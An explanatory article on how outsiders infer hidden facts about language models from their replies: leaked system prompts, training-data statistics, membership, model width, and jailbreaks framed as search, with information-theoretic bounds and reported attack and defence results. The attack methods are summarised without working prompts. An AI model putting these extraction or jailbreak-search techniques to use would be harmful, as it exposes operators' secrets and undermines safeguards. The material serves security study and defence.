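# Inferring Unknown Properties from a Language Model's Outputs, and What This Says about Jailbreaks

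## What does it mean to infer an unknown property from a model's outputs?

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large collection of writing and produces text piece by piece. Companies build chatbots on these models. A user sees a chatbot's replies, but not the instructions the company placed before the conversation, the training data, or the boundary between requests the chatbot answers and requests it doesn't. All of these affect the replies, so a patient user can often infer them from the replies. Security researchers study how much users can infer this way, and how quickly.

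In April 2023, a user named An obtained hidden instructions of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, by questioning it. According to Fortune (2023), My AI was instructed to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend", keep up an easy back-and-forth, avoid monologues and give concise answers. Even without obtaining the wording, An could have learned something about the instructions by asking twenty ordinary questions. If all twenty replies were short and chatty, an instruction to write at length would be very unlikely. An instruction to be brief would become more likely, though some models are brief without one. Each reply changes how likely each possible instruction is, and after enough replies few possibilities remain.

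Hidden instructions can concern more serious matters than tone, as in the case Ofonagoro reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (2026). Whether such an instruction exists is a yes-or-no question. A user who suspects one can ask about privacy complaints and note whether the reply avoids the subject. Avoidance is only weak evidence of the instruction, because a model may avoid a subject for other reasons.

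### What comes back from a query

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text before repeating the step. The tokens it picks make up the answer. Some providers also return the token probabilities through an API, the interface by which other software queries the model. A model may open its answer with "No" whether that word had a probability of 0.51 or 0.98, and the user can tell how close the answer came to being "Yes" only from the probability.

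Many recent models also write out some working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers differ in how much of the trace they share. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, Claude models never return the raw trace. A programmer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary only on request, but it reports exactly how many reasoning tokens the model used. Google offers summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. Token probabilities have also become harder to get. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them.

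The company's hidden instructions are called the system prompt. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) define system prompts as directives that developers set in advance. They analysed 1,309 real system prompts and studied what users think of them. People care strongly about these hidden instructions, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI*, an account of the work by the research centre RC Trust. Some system prompts set a tone of voice, and others forbid outputs such as hate speech or help with making a bomb, to use Fortune's examples.

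A refusal is a reply that declines a request. It may come from the model, if the developer trained it to decline requests of that kind, or from a filter, a separate program that screens inputs and outputs. Some refusals include a label, from which the user learns which rule the request touched. For example, Anthropic warns programmers that trying to get a model to include its internal reasoning in its answer may lead to a refusal in the category "reasoning_extraction". A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer that its developer or operator trained or configured it to refuse.

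Developers sometimes want to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book. Unlearning is further training with that aim. It does not always remove the content completely, and a relearning attack is an attempt to recover it.

### The target property and the observable signal

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a common description for several of these situations. The target property T is the fact the attacker wants to learn and doesn't know when sending the query. The observable signal Z is everything the attacker sees in return, including the answer text and, where the provider shows them, the token probabilities and the reasoning trace. "Attacker" is the usual word for whoever makes the inference, even if that person is an auditor working for the operator. Masahiro Kaneko recalls in MBZUAI's *How many queries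 does it take to break an AI?* (2025) that he began to wonder about the risk when the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model's reasoning visible.

T can be a hidden instruction, as it was for An, and then it has as many possible values as there are texts the operator might have written. It can also be a statistic of the training data, such as the share of female patients in the medical records used to train a hospital's chatbot, which is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call estimating such a statistic property inference. Or T can be a text that a developer made the model forget. In one experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin had models unlearn pages from Wikibooks, a library of free textbooks, and then tried to recover each page from its title alone.

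T can also be whether the model will answer a particular prompt or refuse it. Nobody knows the result until they send the prompt, and someone looking for a jailbreak has many candidate prompts and wants to try as few of them as possible. For this reason, Kaneko and Baldwin treat jailbreaks as a case of inference.

### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a reply gives away, one needs a measure of how uncertain the attacker was beforehand. The American engineer Claude Shannon supplied it in 1948. For a quantity T whose possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy

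$$H(T) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes out in bits. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. It is greatest when all $n$ values are equally likely, and then it equals $\log_2 n$. When there are only two values, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula becomes the binary entropy function:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin has $h(0.5) = 1$ bit. A biased coin has less, because an observer can guess the result fairly well. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona give 0.47 bits for a coin that lands one way 90% of the time.

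The possible targets differ widely in how many bits they contain. Whether a model will answer or refuse a prompt is at most one bit. A hidden instruction of 300 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, could contain up to $300 \times \log_2 27$, or about 1,426 bits. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, which reduces the figure to about 700 bits. An attacker who knows how operators usually phrase their prompts has even fewer bits to infer.

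Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Here $H(T \mid Z)$ is the attacker's average uncertainty about T after seeing the signal Z. Ozgur (2024), in *Lecture 19*, notes for a Stanford University course, writes the mutual information as $H(Z) + H(T) - H(Z,T)$, where $H(Z,T)$ is the entropy of the pair. This form shows that mutual information is symmetric in Z and T. It is zero when Z and T are independent, and never negative.

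Take the user who suspects an instruction to avoid privacy complaints, and who thinks it exactly as likely to be there as not. T is then a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. The user asks one question and sorts the reply into "avoids the subject" or "does not". Suppose that this verdict matches the truth 60% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. After reading the reply, the user still faces a 40% chance that the verdict is wrong, so the remaining uncertainty is

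$$h(0.4) = -0.4\log_2 0.4 - 0.6\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.971 \text{ bits}$$

and the reply carried $1 - 0.971$, or about 0.029 bits. Had the verdict always matched, no uncertainty would remain and the reply would have carried the full bit.

A verdict that is right 60% of the time conveys very little information, because only the margin over chance counts and this margin is small. Shannon gave the example of a line that transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It conveys 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If half the symbols were wrong, the line would convey no information, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

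| How often the verdict matches a fair-coin T | Bits carried by one reply |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.919 |
| 100% | 1 |

Close to chance, the number of bits grows with the square of the verdict's margin over 50%. A verdict that is right 55% of the time has half the margin of one that is right 60% of the time, so it carries a quarter of the information. A verdict that is right only 40% of the time carries the same 0.029 bits as one that is right 60% of the time, because the user can believe the opposite. Likewise, a chatbot that always gave a false answer about its instructions would leak as much as one that always gave a true answer.

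The number depends on what the attacker already believes as well as on the model. If the user had started out 90% sure that no such instruction existed, they would have had only 0.47 bits to learn, and the same 60% verdict would have provided about 0.01 bits. The number is also an average, so chatbots that behave very differently can have the same value. A chatbot that gives its instruction away beyond doubt in 2.9% of replies and reveals nothing in the rest also leaks 0.029 bits per reply, but about three users in a hundred would be certain of the instruction after a single question.

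### What the measure covers

The attraction of mutual information for security is that it limits every attacker at once, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet. The argument is short. Let G be the attacker's guess at T, produced from the signal Z by any method whatever. Since G comes from Z, anyone who already has Z learns nothing further about T from G, so $H(T \mid Z, G) = H(T \mid Z)$. Now take Z away and leave only G. Losing evidence cannot, on average, make anyone less uncertain, so $H(T \mid G)$ is at least as large as $H(T \mid Z)$. It follows that

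$$I(G;T) \le I(Z;T)$$

and no amount of cleverness or computing power can put back what the signal did not contain. Shannon wrote of the limits on "any operation on the received signal", and an attacker's analysis is one such operation. For a fair-coin T, a guess that is right with probability $s$ must itself carry at least $1 - h(s)$ bits. A signal worth 0.029 bits therefore cannot support a guess that is right more than 60% of the time.

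This is an upper limit, and an unskilled attacker may learn far less. It also covers only what is included in Z. MBZUAI points out that real systems can leak information in other ways, such as through response times, so a limit calculated from the answer text alone does not apply to an attacker who can also time the responses. A limit calculated for one question may not hold for another, which could draw a more revealing reply, so a limit on all attackers has to assume the most revealing question they could ask.

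The measure doesn't account for whether the thing learned does any harm. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That is true for a telephone engineer, but in security those aspects matter a good deal. One bit about whether a chatbot has orders to be brief counts the same as one bit about whether it has orders to keep quiet about complaints. A dangerous reply can even count for nothing. Suppose T is whether a prompt gets past the refusals, and an attacker is already certain that it will. The reply may then consist entirely of dangerous instructions, yet it carries zero bits about T because the attacker had nothing left to learn about T. MBZUAI acknowledges that Kaneko and Baldwin's study concerns "query complexity, not semantic subtlety".

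Can a jailbreak be treated as learning an unknown property? If so, how many queries must it take, and do attacks on real models match this prediction? What should we measure instead when the danger is the knowledge an attacker gains, with or without a jailbreak? The answers affect how testers should score jailbreaks, how developers should design refusals, and how much of a model's output a provider can safely show.

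## Can outsiders learn facts about a model's training or hidden instructions?

Outsiders can learn some of these facts, some much more precisely than others. With ordinary access, researchers have recovered the hidden instructions of most applications they tried, and have sometimes estimated the make-up of a training set to within two or three percentage points. They have had much less success telling whether a large model was trained on a particular page.

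### The share of women in a set of medical records

Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on their own records. The records as a whole may reveal something the company wants to keep private, such as how many of a hospital's patients have HIV, even if nobody could identify any individual patient.

The main evidence on whether outsiders can infer such shares comes from *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* by Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned three open models, Llama-1, Llama-3 and Pythia, on ChatDoctor's written exchanges between patients and doctors, then tried to infer from the outside what share of the patients were female. To know the right answer, they built training sets of 6,500 exchanges in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, with three sets for each share.

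The experiments used two kinds of fine-tuning. In question-and-answer mode, the model learns to produce only the doctor's reply to a patient's message. In chat-completion mode, it learns to produce the whole exchange, including the patient's part, which usually reveals the patient's gender.

The simpler attack needs only the ability to send prompts. The attacker sends an opening line of the kind a patient might write and lets the model continue. Huang and colleagues collected 2,000 continuations for each of three openings and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the patient in each as female, male or unclear. They dropped the unclear cases and took the ratio, averaging over the openings:

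$$\hat r = \frac{\text{samples labelled female}}{\text{samples labelled female or male}}$$

This assumes that a model that learned mostly from women's questions will write mostly women's questions.

The other attack requires much more knowledge. The attacker must know the base model, the fine-tuning method and the number of records, and must have a set of similar exchanges. The attacker uses these to train comparison models, or "shadow models", on data with known shares of women. Huang and colleagues used seven shares from 20% to 80%, with five or six models for each. They generated about 100,000 texts per opening from each model and counted how many contained each word. In chat-completion mode, "female" and "her" became more frequent as the share of women rose, and "his" and "he" less frequent. They then fitted a small statistical model to predict the share of women from word frequencies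 and applied it to the target's output.

They also asked the model directly for the percentage. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, across the three true shares. For comparison, always answering "50%" would be off by 20, 0 and 20 points, or 13.3 on average.

| Target model and fine-tuning mode | Asking the model | Counting outputs | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, question-and-answer | 15.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
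| Pythia, question-and-answer | no answer | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3, question-and-answer | 13.0 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-1, chat completion | 16.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, chat completion | no answer | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3, chat completion | 12.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Asking the model works about as well as always answering "50%". In chat-completion mode, counting outputs works best for all three models, and the attacker doesn't need the comparison models. In question-and-answer mode, counting works worse than always answering "50%". Using word frequencies works better in that mode, though for Pythia it is only slightly better than always answering "50%".

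### Why more queries do not always help

Suppose that a model's outputs mirror its training data exactly, that the true share of women is 0.65, and that the attacker has 1,000 labelled samples. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

so about 95% of such estimates would fall between 0.62 and 0.68. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the terms of the previous section, an attacker who began with no idea where between 0 and 1 the share lay has gained about 4 bits after 1,000 samples, and every further quadrupling adds one bit.

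Outputs may not mirror the training data, however. If the share of women in the outputs is $p = r + b$, where $r$ is the true share and $b$ is the bias, then the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r - r)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks as the number of samples $n$ grows. For Llama-1 in question-and-answer mode, the counting method was off by 36.5 points when the true share was 30%, by 15.5 points at 50% and by 1.5 points at 70%. Sampling error with thousands of samples is only about one point. The errors look like those of a model that writes about women roughly two thirds of the time whatever its fine-tuning data contained. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1 wrote about women 64.2% of the time. The attacker was therefore measuring mainly the base model, and a million more samples would have measured it more precisely.

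The bias is small in chat-completion mode, so not many queries are needed. For Llama-3, the average error fell below 2 points with 500 samples.

The word-frequency attack is less affected by bias because the comparison models show the attacker how a given training share affects the output. But these models must have the same bias as the target. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama-1 with comparison models built on Llama-3, the error in question-and-answer mode rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20 for true shares of 30% and 70%, about the same error as always guessing 50%.

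### Diagnoses

Huang and colleagues also estimated the share of patients who consulted a doctor about mental disorders (5.10% of 50,000 exchanges), digestive disorders (12.68%) and childbirth (10.6%). They used only the counting method, because it is hard to assemble matched data for several properties at once. The errors are again in percentage points. The rows marked "before" give the error from counting the outputs of a model that had not been trained on ChatDoctor.

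| Model | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before | 3.45 | 4.19 | 9.88 |
| Llama-1, question-and-answer | 2.55 | 3.94 | 7.95 |
| Llama-1, chat completion | 1.76 | 1.44 | 6.99 |
| Pythia, before | 1.84 | 9.57 | 9.85 |
| Pythia, question-and-answer | 1.82 | 3.71 | 7.63 |
| Pythia, chat completion | 1.88 | 1.84 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3, before | 3.45 | 4.64 | 10.32 |
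| Llama-3, question-and-answer | 1.43 | 1.80 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3, chat completion | 0.63 | 1.82 | 4.59 |

An error of 1.8 points is small relative to the true share for digestive disorders, but it is more than a third of the true share for mental disorders. Pythia's error on mental disorders was the same before and after fine-tuning, so its low error there is not evidence of a leak. The method fails for childbirth, where its estimates miss the true share of 10.6% by 4.6 to 8 points. Before fine-tuning, only 0.28% of Llama-3's texts mentioned childbirth, which Huang and colleagues suspect was a result of safety training.

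Direct questions occasionally produced accurate answers. Llama-1's estimate for the share of digestive disorders was within 0.2 points, but its estimate for childbirth was off by 9.2 points, so the accurate answer was probably luck.

### Training a model to imply a different ratio

A company could try to hide the share by distorting the outputs. One easy way is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 in chat-completion mode. For true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, the counting method gave 36%, 52% and 70% at the normal temperature of 1, and 20%, 45% and 87% at a temperature of 0.5.

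Those estimates are less accurate but further apart, so an attacker who knows the temperature can correct them and may even find the three cases easier to distinguish. A distortion doesn't hide information from an attacker who understands it, just as a chatbot known to always give false answers leaks as much as an honest one.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried a more thorough distortion in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. The company picks a ratio it is happy for outsiders to infer, such as 50% women, and trains the fine-tuned model further until its outputs show that ratio. This further training doesn't require access to the original records.

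They adapted two methods that developers normally use to make replies more helpful or safer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the company samples outputs and pairs texts about women with texts about men. If the model writes about women too rarely for the chosen ratio, the training raises the probability of the text about women in each pair relative to the text about men. If the model writes about women too often, the training does the reverse. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the company draws a batch of outputs, measures the ratio, rewards the outputs that would move it towards the goal, and updates the model. It repeats this with new batches until the ratio is close enough.

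They tested both on Llama-1 with ChatDoctor, and on Qwen-2.5 with MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems. The hidden property in MedCalc-Bench was the share of problems that concerned a certain kidney-function equation. The true shares were 3%, 5% and 7%, and the chosen ratio was 5%. For comparison, they also tried temperature changes and subsampling, which means discarding records until the training set has the chosen ratio and then fine-tuning again. The table covers chat-completion mode. A larger error means better protection, and the last column shows how many calculation problems the model still solved.

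| Defence | ChatDoctor error, counting | ChatDoctor error, word frequencies | MedCalc error, counting | MedCalc error, word frequencies | MedCalc accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 37.4% |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 34.9% |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 2.64 | 1.05 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 37.0% |
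| Always answering the chosen ratio | 13.0 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |

On ChatDoctor, the defence defeats the counting attack it was built for. The word-frequency attack becomes less accurate but still clearly beats a constant answer. MedCalc-Bench is a weak test because the undefended model leaked little. The attacks were off by about 1 point, compared with 1.3 for a constant answer.

DPO and GRPO reduce the model's usefulness only slightly. Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench fell by less than one point with either method, compared with 2.5 points with subsampling and 6.5 with the temperature change. The quality score on ChatDoctor also barely changed, but this is weak evidence that usefulness was preserved, because the model scored just as high before it was trained on ChatDoctor.

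Huang and colleagues explain why one such defence cannot cover every estimator. Ideally, the defended model would behave exactly like a model trained on data with the chosen ratio, but the company would have to train that second model to know how it behaves. In practice, the defence controls only one number, the share of outputs about women. Each estimator relies on different features of the text, so controlling one feature does not guarantee control of the others. On prompts that the defence had not trained on, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true share of women.

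DPO also seems to overcorrect. On the same prompts, the correlation between "his" and the share of women went from −0.93 to +0.54, so models whose training data had a higher share of women used "his" more. An attacker who knew about the defence could in principle exploit the reversed pattern or give the comparison models the same extra training. The experiments did not test such an attacker.

### Hidden instructions

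Estimating a share of patients takes hundreds of samples, even though the share is a single number. A system prompt contains far more bits, but a single reply can include all of it. A later section covers how many queries it takes in principle to recover such a text.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took adversarial queries from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their system prompts. Rates by platform ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

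Leaks are hard to check because the prompts are secret. Yang and colleagues asked the developer where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers independently accepted it. A model that makes up a prompt will often make up a different one next time, so agreement is good evidence, though not proof, that the content is right. It doesn't establish the exact wording. The earlier *PLeak* (2024) applied a stricter standard, and its automated search for effective queries recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of 50 applications on Poe.

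About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt, so such instructions clearly don't offer reliable protection. The figure doesn't show whether they help at all, because that also depends on how common they were among the 136 applications that did not leak. Yang and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attacks, attention shifted away from the protective instruction and towards the attacker's query in the first part of the reply. Their defence adds trained numerical inputs after the instruction to counter this shift.

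Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which is enough for a competitor to copy it. About 1.6% also contained secrets such as access keys to other services, and 2.9% contained personal details of the developer. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a developer used a particular text in training. A copyright holder might want to know this about a book, or a patient about a medical record. T is then a single bit. Most methods rely on models tending to give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on. Researchers usually score a method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text that wasn't in the training data. Random guessing gives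 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Strong attacks need comparison models here too, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a commercial model to attack it. To find out what such an attack could achieve, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 smaller models with up to a billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). When a model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made texts easier to detect. For one small model, showing half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

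*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure on larger models. It tested OLMo 2, a model family with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters, and matched training texts with outside texts of similar wording, date and quality. The best of 18 methods for telling the two groups apart had an average AUC of 0.68. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a guess based on them is right about 63% of the time and gives about 0.05 bits of information about whether a text was in the training data.

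However, these averages combine very different results. In the largest model, school mathematics problems from a purpose-built collection were almost perfectly detectable, while detection of ordinary web pages was close to chance.

Some published results are much higher. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) repeatedly asked a model for the next word of a passage and estimated each word's probability from the text of its answers alone. They report AUCs of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

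These figures come from a sample of 240 short texts from the WikiMIA-25 benchmark. The first WikiMIA and its 2024 successor compare old Wikipedia text with text written after the models' training, so a method can score well by detecting signs of a text's age. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups in their own test, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. If WikiMIA-25 has the same design, 0.91 may overstate how well an attacker can learn whether a text was in the training data.

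### The width of a commercial model

In 2024, two groups showed that token probabilities reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a fixed matrix $W$ to produce a score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary. Companies often keep $h$, called the hidden dimension, secret because it indicates the model's size. Since $h$ is much smaller than $l$, the tens of thousands of scores can vary in only $h$ independent ways.

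An attacker who collects complete lists of scores for many prompts will therefore find that, after the first $h$ lists, every new one is a combination of earlier ones. This number, $h$, is the model's hidden dimension. For an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough to reveal it.

APIs at the time returned scores for only a few top tokens, but they let users raise the score of any token, so an attacker could make each token appear in the results in turn. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to find that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered the whole matrix $W$ of both models, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from outputs. They also determined the dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked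 them not to publish.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the embedding size of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurement came out between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues, making the attack harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought the changes had a drawback, because customers could use the same measurements to detect when a provider had replaced a model without telling them. Token probabilities have since become even less available, as with OpenAI's reasoning models.

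### A target that stays the same

In all these cases, the value of T was fixed before the attacker sent the first query. The hospital already had its patients, the operator had written the prompt, and the developer had chosen the training texts and the model's width. Queries don't change T, so every reply is evidence about the same unknown, and an attacker can combine replies collected at different times.

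The total has a ceiling when the attacker keeps asking the same question. Let $P$ stand for the model's probabilities for all possible replies to that question. If each reply is a fresh draw from $P$, the replies depend on T only through $P$, and so

$$I(Z_1, \dots, Z_n; T) \le I(P; T)$$

for any number of repetitions $n$. Repetition teaches the attacker what $P$ is and nothing beyond that. Niu and colleagues saw their results on an open model level off after about 70 samples per word. Past that point, the attacker has to ask something else or find a better way to interpret the replies. The evidence also goes out of date if the target changes, for instance when an operator rewrites the system prompt.

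## How can a jailbreak be described as learning an unknown property?

Kaneko and Baldwin treat a jailbreak as inference because only the reply shows whether a prompt works. Their target property T is the success flag, a yes-or-no value for whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. But if the attacker can tell from the reply whether the jailbreak succeeded, there is nothing to infer. The account works better if T is the full set of prompts the model answers, because each reply can then be evidence about prompts the attacker hasn't tried.

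### What the framing is for

Most research on attacks reports a success rate against the number of queries. This shows how fast one method worked on one model, but not how fast the best possible method would work or how much faster attacks would become if the provider also returned token probabilities. Kaneko and Baldwin wanted a limit on attack speed that depends only on how much information each reply reveals. As MBZUAI suggests, researchers could then judge an attack by how close it comes to that limit, instead of calling the fastest method so far the best.

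They also wanted one limit to cover several kinds of attack. T is a single yes-or-no value in a jailbreak and a whole text in system-prompt leakage and relearning, but the rest of the description stays the same. (Kaneko and Baldwin's relearning attacker only sends prompts, whereas Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, use "relearning" for attacks that train the model further.)

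### Three possible meanings of T

T could be a fixed hidden fact, such as the wording of a system prompt, which makes the mathematics straightforward. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a study of privacy in text generation, uses mutual information to measure the leak over a whole session. The leak is the observer's uncertainty about T at the start minus their average uncertainty at the end. If there are 1,024 equally likely secrets and the observer always ends up with four equally likely ones, the session has leaked $10 - 2 = 8$ bits.

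T could also be the success flag of one prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin define it this way when they write $T = g(Y)$, where $Y$ is the model's reply and $g$ is a fixed rule that sorts replies into successes and failures. Anyone who has the reply can apply the rule, so no uncertainty about T remains. If the prompt works with probability $p$, then

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) = h(p)$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy function. Token probabilities and reasoning traces can't add to this number, because the answer text has already settled the flag. Nor does the number show how easy the jailbreak was. A prompt that works 1% of the time and a prompt that works 99% of the time both give 0.08 bits.

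Finally, T could be the whole pattern, a list of every possible prompt and whether the model answers it. A model's outputs are partly random, so the same prompt may fail once and work the next time. Strictly, then, the list should give the probability that the model answers each prompt. The pattern stays the same until the operator changes the model or its filters. Each reply is direct evidence about one prompt and indirect evidence about similar ones. If a model refuses a request in five different wordings, a sixth wording of the same kind will probably fail too.

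### Why the meaning has to stay the same

Kaneko and Baldwin use T in more than one sense. They compute T from each reply, but in their theorem every reply depends on the same T, and in their appendix they describe T as "fixed during the test". In the first version, from October 2025, they also assumed that each query comes with its own independent pair of Z and T. They dropped that assumption in the final version but still compute T from the reply. In the experiments, T is a success label for all three kinds of attack, even where the theory treats it as an entire text.

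The difference can change the result completely. According to the theorem, an attacker who accepts a probability of failure $\varepsilon$ needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries, where $I$ is the number of bits leaked per query. Suppose that every prompt works with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure. Each flag carries $h(0.99) \approx 0.081$ bits, so the formula gives a minimum of

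$$\frac{\log_2 100}{0.081} \approx 82 \text{ queries}$$

One query is enough, since the first prompt works 99% of the time. The formula concerns the number of replies needed to estimate one fixed T, and it doesn't apply to flags that change with each prompt.

If flags were independent, adapting would also be pointless, because an attacker could learn nothing about the next prompt from earlier refusals. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attackers who adapted needed far fewer queries than those who only paraphrased. The two groups used different methods, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is more consistent with a fixed pattern that attackers can learn about than with independent flags.

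### Searching and inferring

People who extract hidden prompts have to infer whether they have succeeded, because they have no original to compare the result with. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) therefore trained a second model to estimate how likely each extracted text was to be genuine. An attacker looking for a jailbreak can usually skip this step, because the reply shows whether the model answered. The reply may not show whether the answer is correct, but that is a question about the world rather than about the model's refusals. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) likewise treats jailbreak success as all-or-nothing, in contrast to the gradual inference of dangerous knowledge.

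Jailbreaking is therefore a search for a prompt that works. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) distinguishes two goals for choosing queries. "Active search" means finding as many members of a class as possible, and "active surveying" means estimating what proportion of all items belong to it. Inferring the share of female patients in a hospital's training data is a kind of surveying. Someone looking for a jailbreak doesn't need to know what share of prompts work, and may need to find only one that works.

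Inference helps with the search because an attacker can use earlier replies to choose the next prompt. Garnett and colleagues proved that a searcher who plans further ahead can outperform a more short-sighted one by an arbitrarily large margin. An attacker may therefore do better by sending a prompt that will probably fail, if the refusal would reveal a lot about the remaining prompts.

The searcher can also stop before knowing everything. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where the aim is to choose a treatment. If one treatment works for every illness that the tests haven't ruled out, the doctor doesn't need to know which illness the patient has. Conversely, a test may rule out many illnesses and leave the choice of treatment as unclear as before. So the number of bits learned is an imperfect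 measure of progress.

An attacker can learn the unknown property completely and still have no prompt that works. Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether the operator has switched on a filter that blocks all of the attacker's prompts, and the model would answer every one of them without it. The attacker can infer from a single refusal that the filter is on, and so that the remaining prompts will fail too.

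An attacker can also find a jailbreak after learning only a small part of the unknown property. Suppose each of an attacker's 1,000 prompts works or fails independently with equal probability, so the full pattern of successes and failures contains 1,000 bits. If the first prompt works, the attacker has a jailbreak after learning one bit and still knows nothing about whether the other 999 work.

Kaneko and Baldwin use one symbol for the probability that the attack fails and another for the probability that the attacker's estimate of T is wrong. However, they define the minimum number of queries using the first probability and prove their theorem about the second. In the filter example, the attack is certain to fail even though the estimate is certain to be right.

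### One working prompt among 1,024

Suppose an attacker has 1,024 candidate prompts, exactly one of which works, and has no reason to favour any of them. The unknown property T is which prompt works. T stays the same throughout and contains $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information.

If each reply shows only whether that prompt worked, the attacker has to test the candidates one at a time. This takes about 512 tries on average. The first test yields

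$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{1024}\right) \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

because the attacker is almost sure beforehand that it will fail. Now suppose that each reply also reveals which half of the remaining candidates contains the working prompt. Each reply then carries one bit, and ten replies leave a single candidate. More detailed replies would shorten the search further.

| What each reply reveals | Bits in the first reply | Queries needed |
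|---|---|---|
| Whether this prompt works | 0.011 | about 512 on average |
| Which half contains the working prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Which quarter contains it | 2 | 5 |
| Which of 32 equal groups contains it | 5 | 2 |

In the last three rows, the attacker may need one more query to send the prompt after identifying it.

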